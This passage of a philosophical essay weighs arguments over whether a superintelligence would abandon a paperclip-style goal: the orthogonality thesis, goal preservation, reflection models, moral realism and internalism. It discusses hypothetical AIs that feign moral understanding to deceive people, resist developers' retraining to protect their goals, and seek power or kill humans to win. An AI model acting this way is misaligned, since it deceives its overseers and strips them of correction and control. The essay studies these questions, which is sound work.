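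Two of the authors, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer, who is famous for his arguments against eating meat, expected the students to buy less of it. The third, Schwitzgebel, judging by the ethicists' behavior, wrongly expected no detectable change. The authors obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52 percent in the other group. In a questionnaire about a week after the discussions, 43 percent of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the second.

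The design had weaknesses. The teaching assistants had chosen their topics, and all those who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, so students may have responded to the person as much as to the argument. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, therefore repeated the study with 730 students and with assistants whose diets varied. Half of the students saw footage from factory farms. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent, and the footage did not affect this increase. Meat fell from 51 to 42 percent of the larger purchases, while a comparison group of students outside the classes showed no change. This time, however, the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students they taught.

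A single reading and a discussion can change what some people do, but the change may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jalil and colleagues in which economics students heard about the effects of meat on health and the climate. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent of their purchases, then gradually returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

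This is the best experimental support for premise 2 in the literature that Schwitzgebel and his colleagues review, but it is limited. They chose meat as the topic partly because the philosophers who write about it mostly agree on which way students should move, and the assigned reading argued for only one side. The experiments show that teachers can push people towards a conclusion the teachers have already picked. Aaronson's argument requires that learning push people towards better conclusions even when nobody has picked them in advance.

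### Evidence from one kind of mind

Yudkowsky's objection would still apply even if all these studies had favoured Aaronson. In his comment under the post, he wrote that the evidence is "all within humans". People mostly have the same emotions and desires, examine themselves from similar angles and, in recent times, share much of their culture. Yudkowsky accepts that greater intelligence might change an alien mind's motives, but he doubts that it would change them in the same direction as ours. He thinks such a mind could reflect on its goals and still settle on unfriendly ones.

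This objection to premise 1 is compatible with everything Aaronson believes about schools, abolition and the Enlightenment, but if it is right, none of that carries over to machines. More history can't answer it, because history is evidence about people, and premise 1 always had a gap between people and machines.

Jisk, another commenter, guessed that about 80 percent of human values are common to everyone, including people who seem as different as Hitler, Gandhi and Bertrand Russell, and about 95 percent are common to everyone except psychopaths. A machine might share 20 percent, such as the desire for security, and training might add another 20. Jisk made up these figures, and it is unclear how anyone would count values. Still, Jisk's view would explain why education can look so powerful. If people start with similar values, a small shift in what they care about may be enough to turn them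 against slavery, but the same shift would do little for a mind that started with different ones.

A simpler reply, which doesn't depend on alien minds, is that most people already want others not to suffer, so they tend to behave better once they learn what causes suffering. If a factory owner who cares about the workers discovers that dust in the workshop is ruining their lungs, the owner will install fans without acquiring any new final goal. An owner who doesn't care may use the same knowledge to hide the problem from inspectors. A commenter called Christopher argued more generally that greater intelligence gives an agent a better grasp of whatever it was already built or trained to want. This tends to make people more moral, but it leads a paperclip maximizer to make more paperclips.

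This reply challenges premise 2, or at least Aaronson's claim that education has improved people's goals themselves. Much of the history he cites can be read as people learning facts and applying goals they already had. The defenders of slavery told many falsehoods about the people they enslaved, and once readers learned the truth, an ordinary dislike of cruelty could turn them against slavery. The student experiments can be read the same way. The article against eating meat argued that our enjoyment of the taste doesn't justify the animals' enormous suffering, an argument addressed to readers who already think suffering is bad.

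Aaronson could defend his argument with Taylor's doubt that minds divide neatly into beliefs that improve and values that stay fixed. Someone whose sympathies have widened over forty years of reading may not have the same final goals in any useful sense. That seems right about people, and it supports part of premise 2 but not premise 1.

Aaronson anticipated the objection, joking in his post that he was throwing around human metaphors that supposedly don't apply to AI. When Yudkowsky pressed him, he replied that of course his evidence came from humans, since he was introspecting and blogging and had no theorems or experiments. He added that he was far more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about how much anyone can learn about future AI by sitting and thinking.

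If thinking tells us little about future machines, we should doubt confident predictions of safety as well as of danger. Dankane asked Aaronson why he was confident that human analogies would carry over to machines if they were all he had. Aaronson answered that he was far from confident, and that the analogies only lowered his estimate of the danger. The human evidence can lower that estimate only if machines resemble us somewhat in the relevant way. Aaronson thinks they might because he expects them to resemble GPT, which learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

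## Whether a superintelligence would reject a silly goal

Aaronson grants that a machine could master moral philosophy well enough to deceive people while still making paperclips, but he finds it hard to believe that it would "never once use all that learning to question its paperclip directive".

People who learn a lot often question their aims, so it is natural to doubt that a superintelligence would keep a silly one. A trader may read widely, decide that money was a poor thing to want, and retrain as a teacher. If someone had mastered Kant and still cared only about collecting bottle caps, we would suspect that something had gone wrong.

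But a machine could question its goal without changing it. Suppose it writes a flawless essay concluding that nothing justifies a life spent on paperclips. The essay is about whether a good philosopher would find any reason to want paperclips, but the machine chooses whichever action will lead to the most paperclips. It could therefore agree with the whole essay and still go on making them.

Guy Gauvin, a commenter under Aaronson's post, compared such a machine to someone who has learned morality as a set of facts without coming to care about it. He also compared it to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for manipulating symbols, producing replies that a native speaker could have written. Aaronson objected that people outside the room are supposed to be unable to distinguish it from a real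 speaker. That is a fair point about Searle's room, but a paperclip maximizer would be indistinguishable from a decent philosopher only while it had a reason to pretend to be one.

### How an agent judges a change of goal

The standard reply to Aaronson is that an agent judges a proposed change of goal by the goal it has now. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Gandhi, who is offered a pill that he knows will make him want to murder people. Gandhi predicts that he would commit murders if he took it, and he refuses because he thinks murder is terrible. He would be happy with his new desires after taking the pill, but that gives him no reason to take it now.

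A paperclip maximizer would reason in the same way about becoming kind. It predicts that it would build hospitals if it rewrote itself to care about human welfare, and paperclip factories if it didn't. It ranks these two futures only by the number of paperclips they contain. The future with the hospitals contains fewer, so the machine keeps its current goal.

Greater intelligence wouldn't make the machine reject its goal, because it improves the machine's predictions of outcomes without changing how it ranks them. A more intelligent machine would be more certain that being kind results in fewer paperclips. The machine also doesn't have to believe that paperclips are valuable in some deeper sense. It may learn that its goal was the accidental result of careless programming, but this discovery would affect its choice only if it somehow affected the number of paperclips.

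The commenter Darian offered human beings as a counterexample. Natural selection shaped us to leave descendants, yet people choose celibacy and kill their own relatives, and we might even end the species in a nuclear war. If we can escape the goal that produced us, perhaps a machine can too. But leaving descendants was never a goal that people held. A couple deciding whether to use contraception consider what they want, such as time together or a career, not what evolution selected for. The example supports MIRI's analogy with evolution, since a machine might be guided no more by its makers' intentions than we are by what evolution selected for.

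The standard reply is most convincing for a program that stores its goal separately from its reasoning. The chess program Stockfish, for example, searches through possible moves and scores the results, and searching deeper doesn't change what counts as a win. The commenter Christopher, who gave this example, said that Stockfish will never behave morally however well it plays, and he considered the orthogonality thesis practically a theorem for programs of this type.

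Aaronson partly concedes the point when writing about himself. He describes a lifelong hatred of bullies and of everyone who fears other people's intellect. He says he seems to be "programmed" that way, and is probably only slightly more able to deviate from his programming than the paperclip maximizer is from its own. He has read plenty of philosophy since he was bullied at school, but he still holds this value and plainly doesn't want to give it up.

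### A machine with two goals

Aaronson has a stronger argument when he doubts that the machine would have only one goal. He suggests that future AIs might have partial or malleable goals, and that if "the pursuit and application of wisdom" were among them, the machine would not harvest the iron in our blood to make paperclips. He bases this on a little moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants. Setting moral realism aside, we can ask how much a machine would have to care about wisdom before it stopped making paperclips.

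Suppose a machine gives wisdom a share *w* of the total weight and paperclips the rest, 1 − *w*. It can stay devoted to paperclips or rewrite itself to pursue wisdom. Staying scores 1 on paperclips and 0.2 on wisdom, since even a paperclip manufacturer learns something. Switching scores 0.1 on paperclips and 1 on wisdom. The machine compares the weighted totals:

- Staying is worth (1 − *w*) × 1 + *w* × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8*w*.
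- Switching is worth (1 − *w*) × 0.1 + *w* × 1 = 0.1 + 0.9*w*.

Switching is better when 1.7*w* is greater than 0.9, or when wisdom has more than about 53 percent of the weight.

| Weight on wisdom | Value of staying | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.10 | Stay |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.37 | Stay |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.64 | Switch |
| 100% | 0.20 | 1.00 | Switch |

So the standard reply allows for an agent to change its goals. At 60 percent, the machine gives up paperclips, and its values at the time fully support the change. But it already cared more about wisdom than about paperclips. Aaronson's argument requires *w* to change, and nothing the machine read in the library changed it.

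The threshold depends on the options available. Suppose a compromise, such as making paperclips only from asteroids, scores 0.8 on both goals. It is worth 0.8 whatever the weights are, so the machine prefers it to staying once wisdom has more than 25 percent of the weight. This helps Aaronson's argument a good deal, because a machine could spare us while still wanting paperclips, as long as it cared enough about something else to get its iron from asteroids.

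The scores matter just as much, and here the pessimists have the advantage, because one goal with no natural limit can outweigh several that have one. I have assumed that both goals have a maximum score of 1, but the paperclip score could always go higher. If staying scored 1,000 on paperclips and switching scored 100, with the wisdom scores unchanged, the machine would switch only if wisdom had more than 99.9 percent of the weight.

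### Reflection with more than one end

Yudkowsky's view allows for a paperclip maximizer that examines itself. In his comment under Aaronson's post, he wrote that there are "multiple fixpoints of reflection", meaning sets of values that an agent would still endorse after thinking them over. If there were only one, every mind that reflected for long enough would arrive at it. If there are several, the values a mind ends up with depend on the values it started with, so a machine that starts with the wrong ones may reflect very thoroughly and still be unfriendly.

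A simple equation can illustrate this. Let *v* stand for a mind's values, where 1 is complete devotion to human welfare, −1 is complete devotion to paperclips, and 0 is an even balance. Suppose each round of reflection replaces *v* with

R(*v*) = (3*v* − *v*³) / 2.

A mind that starts at 0.1 leans slightly towards people. Over the next rounds it moves to 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.998, which is almost exactly 1. A mind that starts at −0.1 goes through the same numbers with minus signs and ends up almost exactly at −1. The equation has three fixpoints, −1, 0 and 1, but 0 is unstable. A mind at exactly 0 stays there unless something changes its value, and even the slightest change sends it towards −1 or 1.

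Both minds reflect equally hard and change enormously. Each would look back on its earlier self as muddled and be glad to have thought things through. The gap between them grows from 0.2 to 2, so in this example reflection turns a small difference in values into a total one. That should worry anyone who hopes to get a machine's values roughly right and let it work out the rest, because a machine at 0.1 and one at −0.1 might be very hard to tell apart before they reflect.

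The equation is consistent with the argument about Gandhi's pill, even though the values in the equation change and Gandhi's don't, because the two describe different minds. Gandhi and the pure paperclip maximizer have already settled on what they want, so reflection doesn't change their values, and R(−1) = −1. The minds at 0.1 and −0.1 have mixed values and are still sorting them out.

I chose the equation to have two stable ends, so it proves nothing about real minds. With R(*v*) = (*v* + 1) / 2, every starting point leads to 1. A mind at −0.1 moves to 0.45, then to about 0.73, and even the pure paperclip maximizer moves from −1 to 0 to 0.5. If reflection worked like that, Aaronson would be right to expect the machine to question its directive and reject it. Yudkowsky would ask what could move a mind towards human welfare when it doesn't yet care about human welfare at all.

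Aaronson doesn't strictly need such a pull. Even with several fixpoints, machines might turn out well if nearly all the ones people build start on the right side of the line, and learning from human writing could put them there. The line need not be halfway along, so most starting points might lead somewhere decent, or only a few might. Nobody knows how to measure this, and real values would vary in far more than one dimension, which leaves room for many more than two fixpoints.

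### Where the standard reply is weaker

Gandhi can reject the pill because he knows what he values and what the pill would do to him. A machine with vague goals may have no clear standard for judging a change to itself. Aaronson asks what ChatGPT's goal is, and suggests that it could be being friendly, helpful and inoffensive, or predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) with as few errors as possible, or both, or neither. If there is no fact about which description is correct, there may be no fact about which changes to itself it would approve. Many people are in the same position. A couple deciding whether to have a child may know that parenthood will change what they care about, but may be unable to judge from their present values whether to welcome that.

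A pessimist could answer that a vague mind won't necessarily stay vague. If it has to make long, consistent plans, it will probably have to decide which of its aims come first, and it might choose the wrong ones. This worry seems reasonable, but it implies only that the outcome is uncertain, which is a much weaker claim than the Gandhi argument's conclusion that the machine would keep its goal.

The standard reply also assumes that the machine gets to choose whether its goals change. Developers who train a model change it from outside, without its consent. A machine could prevent this only if it understood what was happening and had a way to resist. Its goals might also drift as it learned, without it ever facing a decision like Gandhi's. The argument implies only that a capable machine would try to protect its goal, not that it would succeed.

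Taylor's point about changing concepts raises a different difficulty. A machine might form its idea of a paperclip from photographs of bent steel wire, then discover that it can make clips a few molecules long, which could never hold paper, and simulated clips that hold simulated pages. Its present goal doesn't settle whether these count, because the question had never come up when the machine acquired the goal. It has to extend the idea somehow, and other considerations could influence how it does so. Still, there is no obvious reason why they would be moral ones, and the machine might well pick simulated clips because they take few resources to make.

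The most promising exception, from Aaronson's point of view, is a machine that is unsure what its goal is, because it could use its learning to question its directive. Suppose that in the two-goal example, *w* is now the probability the machine assigns to being meant to pursue wisdom. The arithmetic is the same, and the machine switches above 53 percent. But evidence can change this probability, whereas it had no effect on the weights. If the machine starts at 40 percent, then reads its makers' old emails and finds that "paperclips" was a typing error, its estimate rises to 90 percent and it switches.

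However, somebody would have to build the machine to aim at whatever its makers intended, because only then would the emails count as evidence about its goal. An ordinary paperclip maximizer could learn about the typing error and still have no reason to change its goal.

An agent may also have a practical reason to change its goals, as in Bostrom's example of promise-keeping. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) extends this idea to bargaining, threats and blackmail. Suppose a rival threatens to destroy a million paperclips unless the machine hands over ten thousand. A machine that cared only about paperclips would hand them over. If it rewrote itself to hate giving in to threats, and the rival could see that it had, the rival would gain nothing by making the threat. The machine would then end up with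 more paperclips than if it had kept them as its only goal.

They argue that machines in fierce competition might all converge on nearly the same goals, those best suited to influencing the others. This conflicts with the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, because the changes in a machine's goals would depend on its intelligence. But the goals would be whatever helped in bargaining, and they say that nothing in their analysis weakens the case that AI is dangerous.

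A reviewer of the paper objected that the machine might not have to change its goals. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows whatever policy it would have been best to commit to in advance. Such an agent would refuse to pay the blackmailer while still caring only about paperclips. The reviewer thought a machine would adopt this theory rather than change its goals, but claimed only that the theory handles at least some of these cases.

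### Whether a silly goal is a failure of intelligence

Everyone discussed so far has treated wanting paperclips as odd but not mistaken. Other sceptics think it would be a mistake, and that anything clever enough to be dangerous would have the sense to avoid it.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made this argument in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence*, published on his website, Idle Words. He takes the orthogonality thesis to mean that you could no more talk a machine out of its values than persuade someone that pain feels good, and he doesn't believe it. He says that complex minds probably have complex motives, and that this may be part of what it means to be intelligent. He suggests, half-jokingly, that a paperclip maximizer would be more likely to spend its time writing poems about paperclips than destroying the universe. But his evidence is open to the complaint Yudkowsky made about Aaronson's,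 that the complex minds we know all evolved, and evolution gave them many desires to begin with.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has defended a more careful version for years. On 20 September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate about AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate but stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the paperclip maximizer that uses our bodies as raw material.

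An idea can be preposterous and still be coherent. The philosopher John Danaher, quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 9*, wrote that the paperclip maximizer seems logically consistent at first glance, though he went on to look for objections. Pinker's complaint is closer to saying that the machine is both brilliant and stupid. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he mocked the idea of a machine that is clever enough to take over the world but wrecks it by misunderstanding an instruction. He argued that intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means. A machine that understood the order "make paperclips" would therefore know that nobody wanted it to kill the customers.

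Pinker is right that the machine would know what we meant, and this is a good objection to stories in which a computer takes an order too literally. But Bostrom's paperclip maximizer need not misunderstand anything. *Varieties of Doom* disputes Bostrom's account of whether an AI would understand the goals we mean to give it, and one commenter there replies that understanding is not the core issue.

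Pinker's own position makes this hard for him to dismiss. In the same book he argued that a smart machine need not want power, because goals are separate from intelligence. He made a similar point when he debated Aaronson in 2022, ridiculing the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on the forum post *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complained that he had overlooked instrumental convergence, since a machine could seek power as a means without any lust for it. Separating goals from intelligence also implies that intelligence doesn't supply sensible goals. Pinker can still say that an intelligent machine would carry out its orders sensibly, but only by assuming that it already wants to do what people ask.

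Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He first addressed Pinker's claim that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. He answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that their abilities tend to improve together. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training for those tasks.

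This part of the exchange is about ability, but it also bears on goals. If so many skills develop together, an optimist might hope that good sense about goals would develop with them. A more capable model probably would be better at telling which goals people find absurd, but a paperclip maximizer could use that skill to conceal what it was doing. Pinker's picture of intelligence as a patchwork gives even less reason for this hope. If a system can be excellent at some problems and poor at others, it could be excellent at engineering and poor at choosing its aims. Pinker could fairly reply that a machine with gaps like that would be less likely to defeat us.

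Alexander and Pinker also disagree about where a bad goal would come from, according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that judges their exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. In its summary, Alexander believes that a machine can have goals its builders never intended. The fictional Rand concedes that people generalize wrongly and find shortcuts to rewards, but replies that a machine "wants nothing" and was built to please. There may be a sense of "want" that applies only to living things, but Stockfish beats everyone who plays it at chess even if it doesn't want to win in that sense.

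Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, returned to the argument on 23 November. He opens with the grimmer ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In it, a superintelligence covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have become an impediment. Pinker regards this as another fantasy of doom. Whether or not the forecast is plausible, it doesn't depend on the machine having a ridiculous goal, since people could be just as much in the way of a machine whose goal was to advance physics. Even if intelligence ruled out silly goals, people would still be at risk unless it also ruled out every respectable-sounding goal that had no place for them.

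## Whether understanding what is right moves an agent

A superintelligence might also give up a murderous goal because it recognizes that the goal is wrong. People who hope for this expect it to discover truths about ethics much as it would discover truths about physics, and then to act on them. Aaronson holds a modest version of this hope. He calls himself "just enough of a moral realist" to hope that a machine with wisdom among its goals would not kill us for paperclips.

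### Three claims

His remark combines three claims:

1. There are moral truths, and they condemn killing people to make paperclips.
2. A superintelligence would discover these truths.
3. Discovering them would move it to act on them.

Moral realism holds that some acts, such as cruelty, are wrong whatever anyone thinks. Even if that is true, a machine might never discover it, or might discover it and carry on as before. A moral realist can therefore still expect no mercy from a superintelligence.

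Aaronson makes the third claim easier to defend by imagining a machine that already wants to apply wisdom, but somebody has to give the machine that goal. If a machine had no interest in wisdom, understanding the moral truth would have to be enough to motivate it, and philosophers have argued for centuries about whether it can be.

### An agent that knows and doesn't care

Imagine a pharmacist who waters down cancer drugs and sells what she saves, knowing that patients die as a result. When a student asks her whether this would be wrong, she gives an excellent lecture on trust and the value of life, concludes that she ought to stop, and goes back to diluting the drugs. The conclusion doesn't motivate her at all, so she isn't struggling with temptation.

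Motivational externalists think she believes that diluting the drugs is wrong but lacks the separate desire to do right that most people have. Motivational internalists think that a sincere moral judgement brings some motivation with it, so a strong internalist denies that she has made one and takes her to mean by "wrong" something like "what other people call wrong". Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and she may be neither.

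Followers of Hume and of Kant disagree about what is wrong with the pharmacist. A Humean says she lacks a desire, such as concern for her patients, which reasoning alone need not supply. On this view she is horrible, but she may not have made any error. A Kantian says she has made an error, because what she does is contrary to reason itself, and a fully rational pharmacist would stop.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that this old dispute could matter a great deal for AI. If greater intelligence brings greater rationality, and full rationality brings morality, then an intelligence explosion would also be a morality explosion. Chalmers recognised that either step could fail. For instance, Kant may have built morality into his idea of reason, in which case a machine could become far more intelligent without becoming more rational in Kant's sense. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's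 view but was not certain. He also noted that a Kantian machine would be harder to steer, since it might reject as irrational the values its makers gave it.

The Kantian hope could fail in another way, according to a 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog. Even if all rational agents converge on the same values, this might apply only to agents with conscious goals and plans, and a short-sighted machine could still be extremely efficient at getting what it wanted.

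### The realist essay and its critics

The pseudonymous blogger Omnizoid (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, defends all three claims, starting from Aaronson's remark about education. The main example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one on Wednesday, although he knows how much it will hurt and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. Omnizoid thinks a fully rational man would see that the day makes no difference, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

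Omnizoid expects a generally intelligent machine to understand ethics because it would understand so much else. A machine that took over the world would have to know calculus, and it would know that there can't be married bachelors. Neither is a fact about physical objects, and Omnizoid thinks that a mind able to discover such truths could discover moral ones too. Omnizoid also argues that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer doesn't make one likely, since we can also imagine a genius who understands everything except that evolution happened, and nobody expects a superintelligence to have that gap.

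Omnizoid puts the chance that moral realism is true at 85 percent and the chance that the orthogonality thesis is true at about 50. Because the argument depends on realism, these figures imply a chance of about 59 percent (0.50 divided by 0.85) that a superintelligence would find and follow the moral truths if there are any. Omnizoid then uses a wager to raise the 85 percent to 92.5, arguing that if realism is false, nothing matters, so extinction wouldn't be bad and we can ignore that possibility. Omnizoid gives this reasoning a 50 percent chance of being right, and so adds half of the remaining 15 percentage points. But a wager can at most give people a reason to act as though realism were true. It can't make realism more likely or cause a machine to behave well.

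Some of the best criticism of *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* came from people who share Omnizoid's realism. In a comment, the philosopher Richard Y Chappell distinguished procedural rationality, which means weighing evidence and avoiding contradictions, from substantive rationality, which means responding correctly to what really matters. Chappell compared the space of beliefs to a spider web with many centres, each a coherent and defensible set of views. Reasoning leads a thinker towards one of these centres, but nothing marks the true one, and from most starting points a thinker would never reach it. Chappell thinks that if we are on the right track about ethics, it is because of where we started, not because of our general intelligence. Omnizoid replied that reasoning not only makes beliefs coherent but also lets us grasp deep new truths.

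Chappell also doubted the comparison with married bachelors, since false views of that kind may turn out to be contradictory, while false moral views don't seem to be. The comparison with calculus has a different weakness. A machine that wants paperclips has a reason to correct its calculus, because mistakes in it will make its factories fall down. Mistakes in its ethics won't stop the factories from working, so the same desire gives it no reason to correct them.

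A commenter called yefreitor agrees with Parfit that the man is irrational, but pointed out that the man wants something ridiculous without being ignorant of anything. Anyone who assumes that a very intelligent agent would not want ridiculous things is assuming what Omnizoid set out to prove. Bostrom had used the same man to make the opposite point to Omnizoid's. The man may be irrational, but he could plan his Tuesday operations with impeccable skill, and Bostrom's thesis is about that kind of skill.

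On LessWrong, a forum where many pessimists write, a commenter under *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* described a program that predicts the results of its possible actions and ranks them by the number of paperclips. Its programmer would need no extra code to make it ignore suffering. The example contradicts Aaronson's suggestion that it normally takes effort to separate intelligence from good goals, at least for programs like this one. Omnizoid answered that a program able to predict so much would probably become generally intelligent and begin to care about other things. Another commenter objected that this takes an extra premise, since moral truths could exist without motivating anybody. Omnizoid agreed, but pointed to the essay's argument for that premise, which is again the example of Parfit's man.

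Brendan Mooney, who rejects moral realism, thought that Aaronson might not need it, since people who vividly imagine living as a slave become less likely to support slavery whether or not there is a moral truth about it. But Mooney also raised what may be the most awkward point for the optimists, which is that it is hard to imagine anyone so ignorant that they would need more information to see what is wrong with turning people into paperclips. On a question that easy, more intelligence may make no difference to an agent that lacks the relevant values.

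### Bostrom's answer to the realists

The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) calls the general form of Omnizoid's argument the motivating belief objection. According to this objection, some true beliefs necessarily motivate anyone who holds them, and a more intelligent agent holds more true beliefs, so a superintelligence must have some goals and can't have others.

Bostrom answered without denying moral truth. Besides his point that old desires might overpower a new belief, he described two ways his thesis could still hold. A mind might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the relevant beliefs. Or it might be so alien that it had nothing corresponding to our beliefs and desires, in which case a theory about how beliefs produce desires would not apply to it. He even allowed for moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them, because a superb planner might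 lack some faculty that full understanding requires.

This last concession may weaken Bostrom's case. *The domain of orthogonality*, a post on LessWrong, objects that if moral truths do motivate whoever grasps them, they rule out a large part of his graph. Bostrom can still defend the thesis for planners with a moral blind spot. But the machine pessimists usually describe knows moral philosophy better than any human being, if only to deceive us, and a blind spot in that subject would be strange. The pessimists would do better to say that expertise in moral philosophy, like the pharmacist's expertise, is not the kind of comprehension that moves anyone.

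### Whether general intelligence includes questioning one's goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse the pessimists of using "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. But when pessimists predict that machines will escape our control, they mean something more like human intelligence, which includes asking whether a task is worth doing. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep deciding which battles matter. They doubt that a machine with only the soldier's kind of intelligence could take over the world, and they see no reason why a machine with the general's kind would never reconsider its goal.

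Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for playing Go. For the pessimists to be right, the program must be able to think that it can't win if somebody switches it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it must apparently be unable to think that stabbing people hurts them, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They consider the distinction between these thoughts arbitrary.

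A line between the thoughts the program could have and those it couldn't would be arbitrary, but the pessimists don't need one. Like the paperclip maximizer that agrees with an essay against its own goal, the program can have all these thoughts without basing its actions on them.

Müller and Cannon anticipate this reply and say that moral insight without moral motivation is an additional assumption that needs support. They also ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous at all, but a machine can lack moral motivation and still have plenty of other motivation, as the pharmacist does. Their request for support is more persuasive, because people do sometimes reconsider their goals, change them and act on the new ones. Anyone who expects a machine never to do this should explain why it would differ from people.

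In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung suggests two explanations. The first is that people may not revise their most basic goals either. Nobody gives up wanting food or oxygen after reflection, and making paperclips might be equally basic for a machine. This seems right about desires, since even a hunger striker still wants to eat. But hunger strikers act against that desire because they also want other things, so the comparison works only for a machine that wants nothing besides paperclips. The second explanation is that people and machines are very different, and that intelligence and goals might be independent in one but not the other.

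### What internalism could prove

Dung also examines an argument from the mathematician Olle Häggström that appears to prove a superintelligence would be moral. If moral truths exist and are knowable, a superintelligence will know them. If strong internalism is true, anyone who judges that an act is right has some motivation to do it. So a superintelligence will have some motivation to do what is right.

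The premises are each fairly popular, though the combination may not be. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 percent towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

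Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what to count as a moral judgement and can't be used to predict what any mind will do. A strong internalist would say that the pharmacist hasn't truly judged the dilution to be wrong, but her patients still get the same weak drugs. A superintelligence might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies only that it didn't mean what it said, which Dung says "is not comforting".

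Neither view of motivation is therefore enough for the realist's argument. If externalism is true, a superintelligence could know the moral truths and ignore them. If strong internalism is true, genuine moral knowledge always brings some motivation, but intelligence no longer guarantees such knowledge. To guarantee both knowledge and motivation, a realist has to add the Kantian idea that whatever makes a mind good at reasoning also makes it care about what is right. Omnizoid believes something like this. It is a substantial claim about how minds work, and no definition of "moral judgement" can establish it.

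The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, has proposed a version of this view that evidence could support. Railton suspects that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, a highly intelligent machine would normally develop moral sensitivity, and nobody could remove it without damaging the machine's other abilities. Dung answers that moral ability isn't the same as moral motivation. But responding properly to someone's pain might already involve wanting it to stop. Still, psychopaths have human brains, so Railton's evidence is open to the same objection that Yudkowsky made to Aaronson's.

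### If the moral truth went against us

Even a superintelligence that found the moral truth and followed it might not spare us, because the truth might not favour human survival. Omnizoid accepts this, and says that if killing us would be objectively good, we shouldn't try to prevent it. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, though they don't advocate it.

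In 2023, a commenter called hnau raised a similar worry with Aaronson. The truths of physics are cold and alien, hnau wrote, and evolution and capitalism are ruthless in their purest forms. So why, hnau asked, would a mind that understood literally everything and needed nothing from us be even slightly compatible with our values? Aaronson replied with a question. If such a mind concluded that he shouldn't exist, shouldn't he also want not to exist, or at least "want to want" it?

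Hnau would resist anyway, owing no loyalty to a universe that didn't care. Aaronson called this a sleight of hand. He wrote that there may be no ultimate reason for any of us to exist, but there is also no reason for us not to. His question was about a mind that understood everything and concluded that you positively should not exist. He didn't see how you could call that mind wrong without denying that it understood everything. He also rejected the romantic picture of the Warsaw ghetto uprising, in which Jews fought on although science and reason had marked them for death. He wrote that the process that marked them was as far from scientific or rational as possible, and was only schoolyard bullying on an enormous scale.

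Aaronson's logic is sound. If there is a fact about whether he should exist, a mind that knows every fact knows that one. But hnau had asked whether the mind would share our values, and Aaronson's example is about what it would conclude. A machine could understand everything, including that we ought to live, and still take our atoms. People could fight it without claiming that it was mistaken. The Warsaw example also suggests a practical problem. The Nazis claimed that science was on their side, and people facing a real machine might be unable to tell whether it understood everything or merely claimed to.

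### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In the 1990s, Yudkowsky thought it obvious that a superintelligence would be moral. He recalls his reasoning in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, a later essay about his mistakes. He had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence would bring "supermorality".

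By 1997 he also had an argument that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* while warning that he doesn't fully trust his memory. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero. Let *p* be the probability that life does have a meaning, and let *b* and *n* be the values, if it does, of building a superintelligence and of not building one. The expected advantage of building is then

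*p*(*b* − *n*) + (1 − *p*)(0 − 0) = *p*(*b* − *n*).

If life is meaningless, it doesn't matter what we do, so we should act as though it has a meaning. People have failed to discover that meaning, so we should build a superintelligence to find it. Anyone who objects that the superintelligence might wipe out humanity is saying either that wiping out humanity would be right or that nothing is right.

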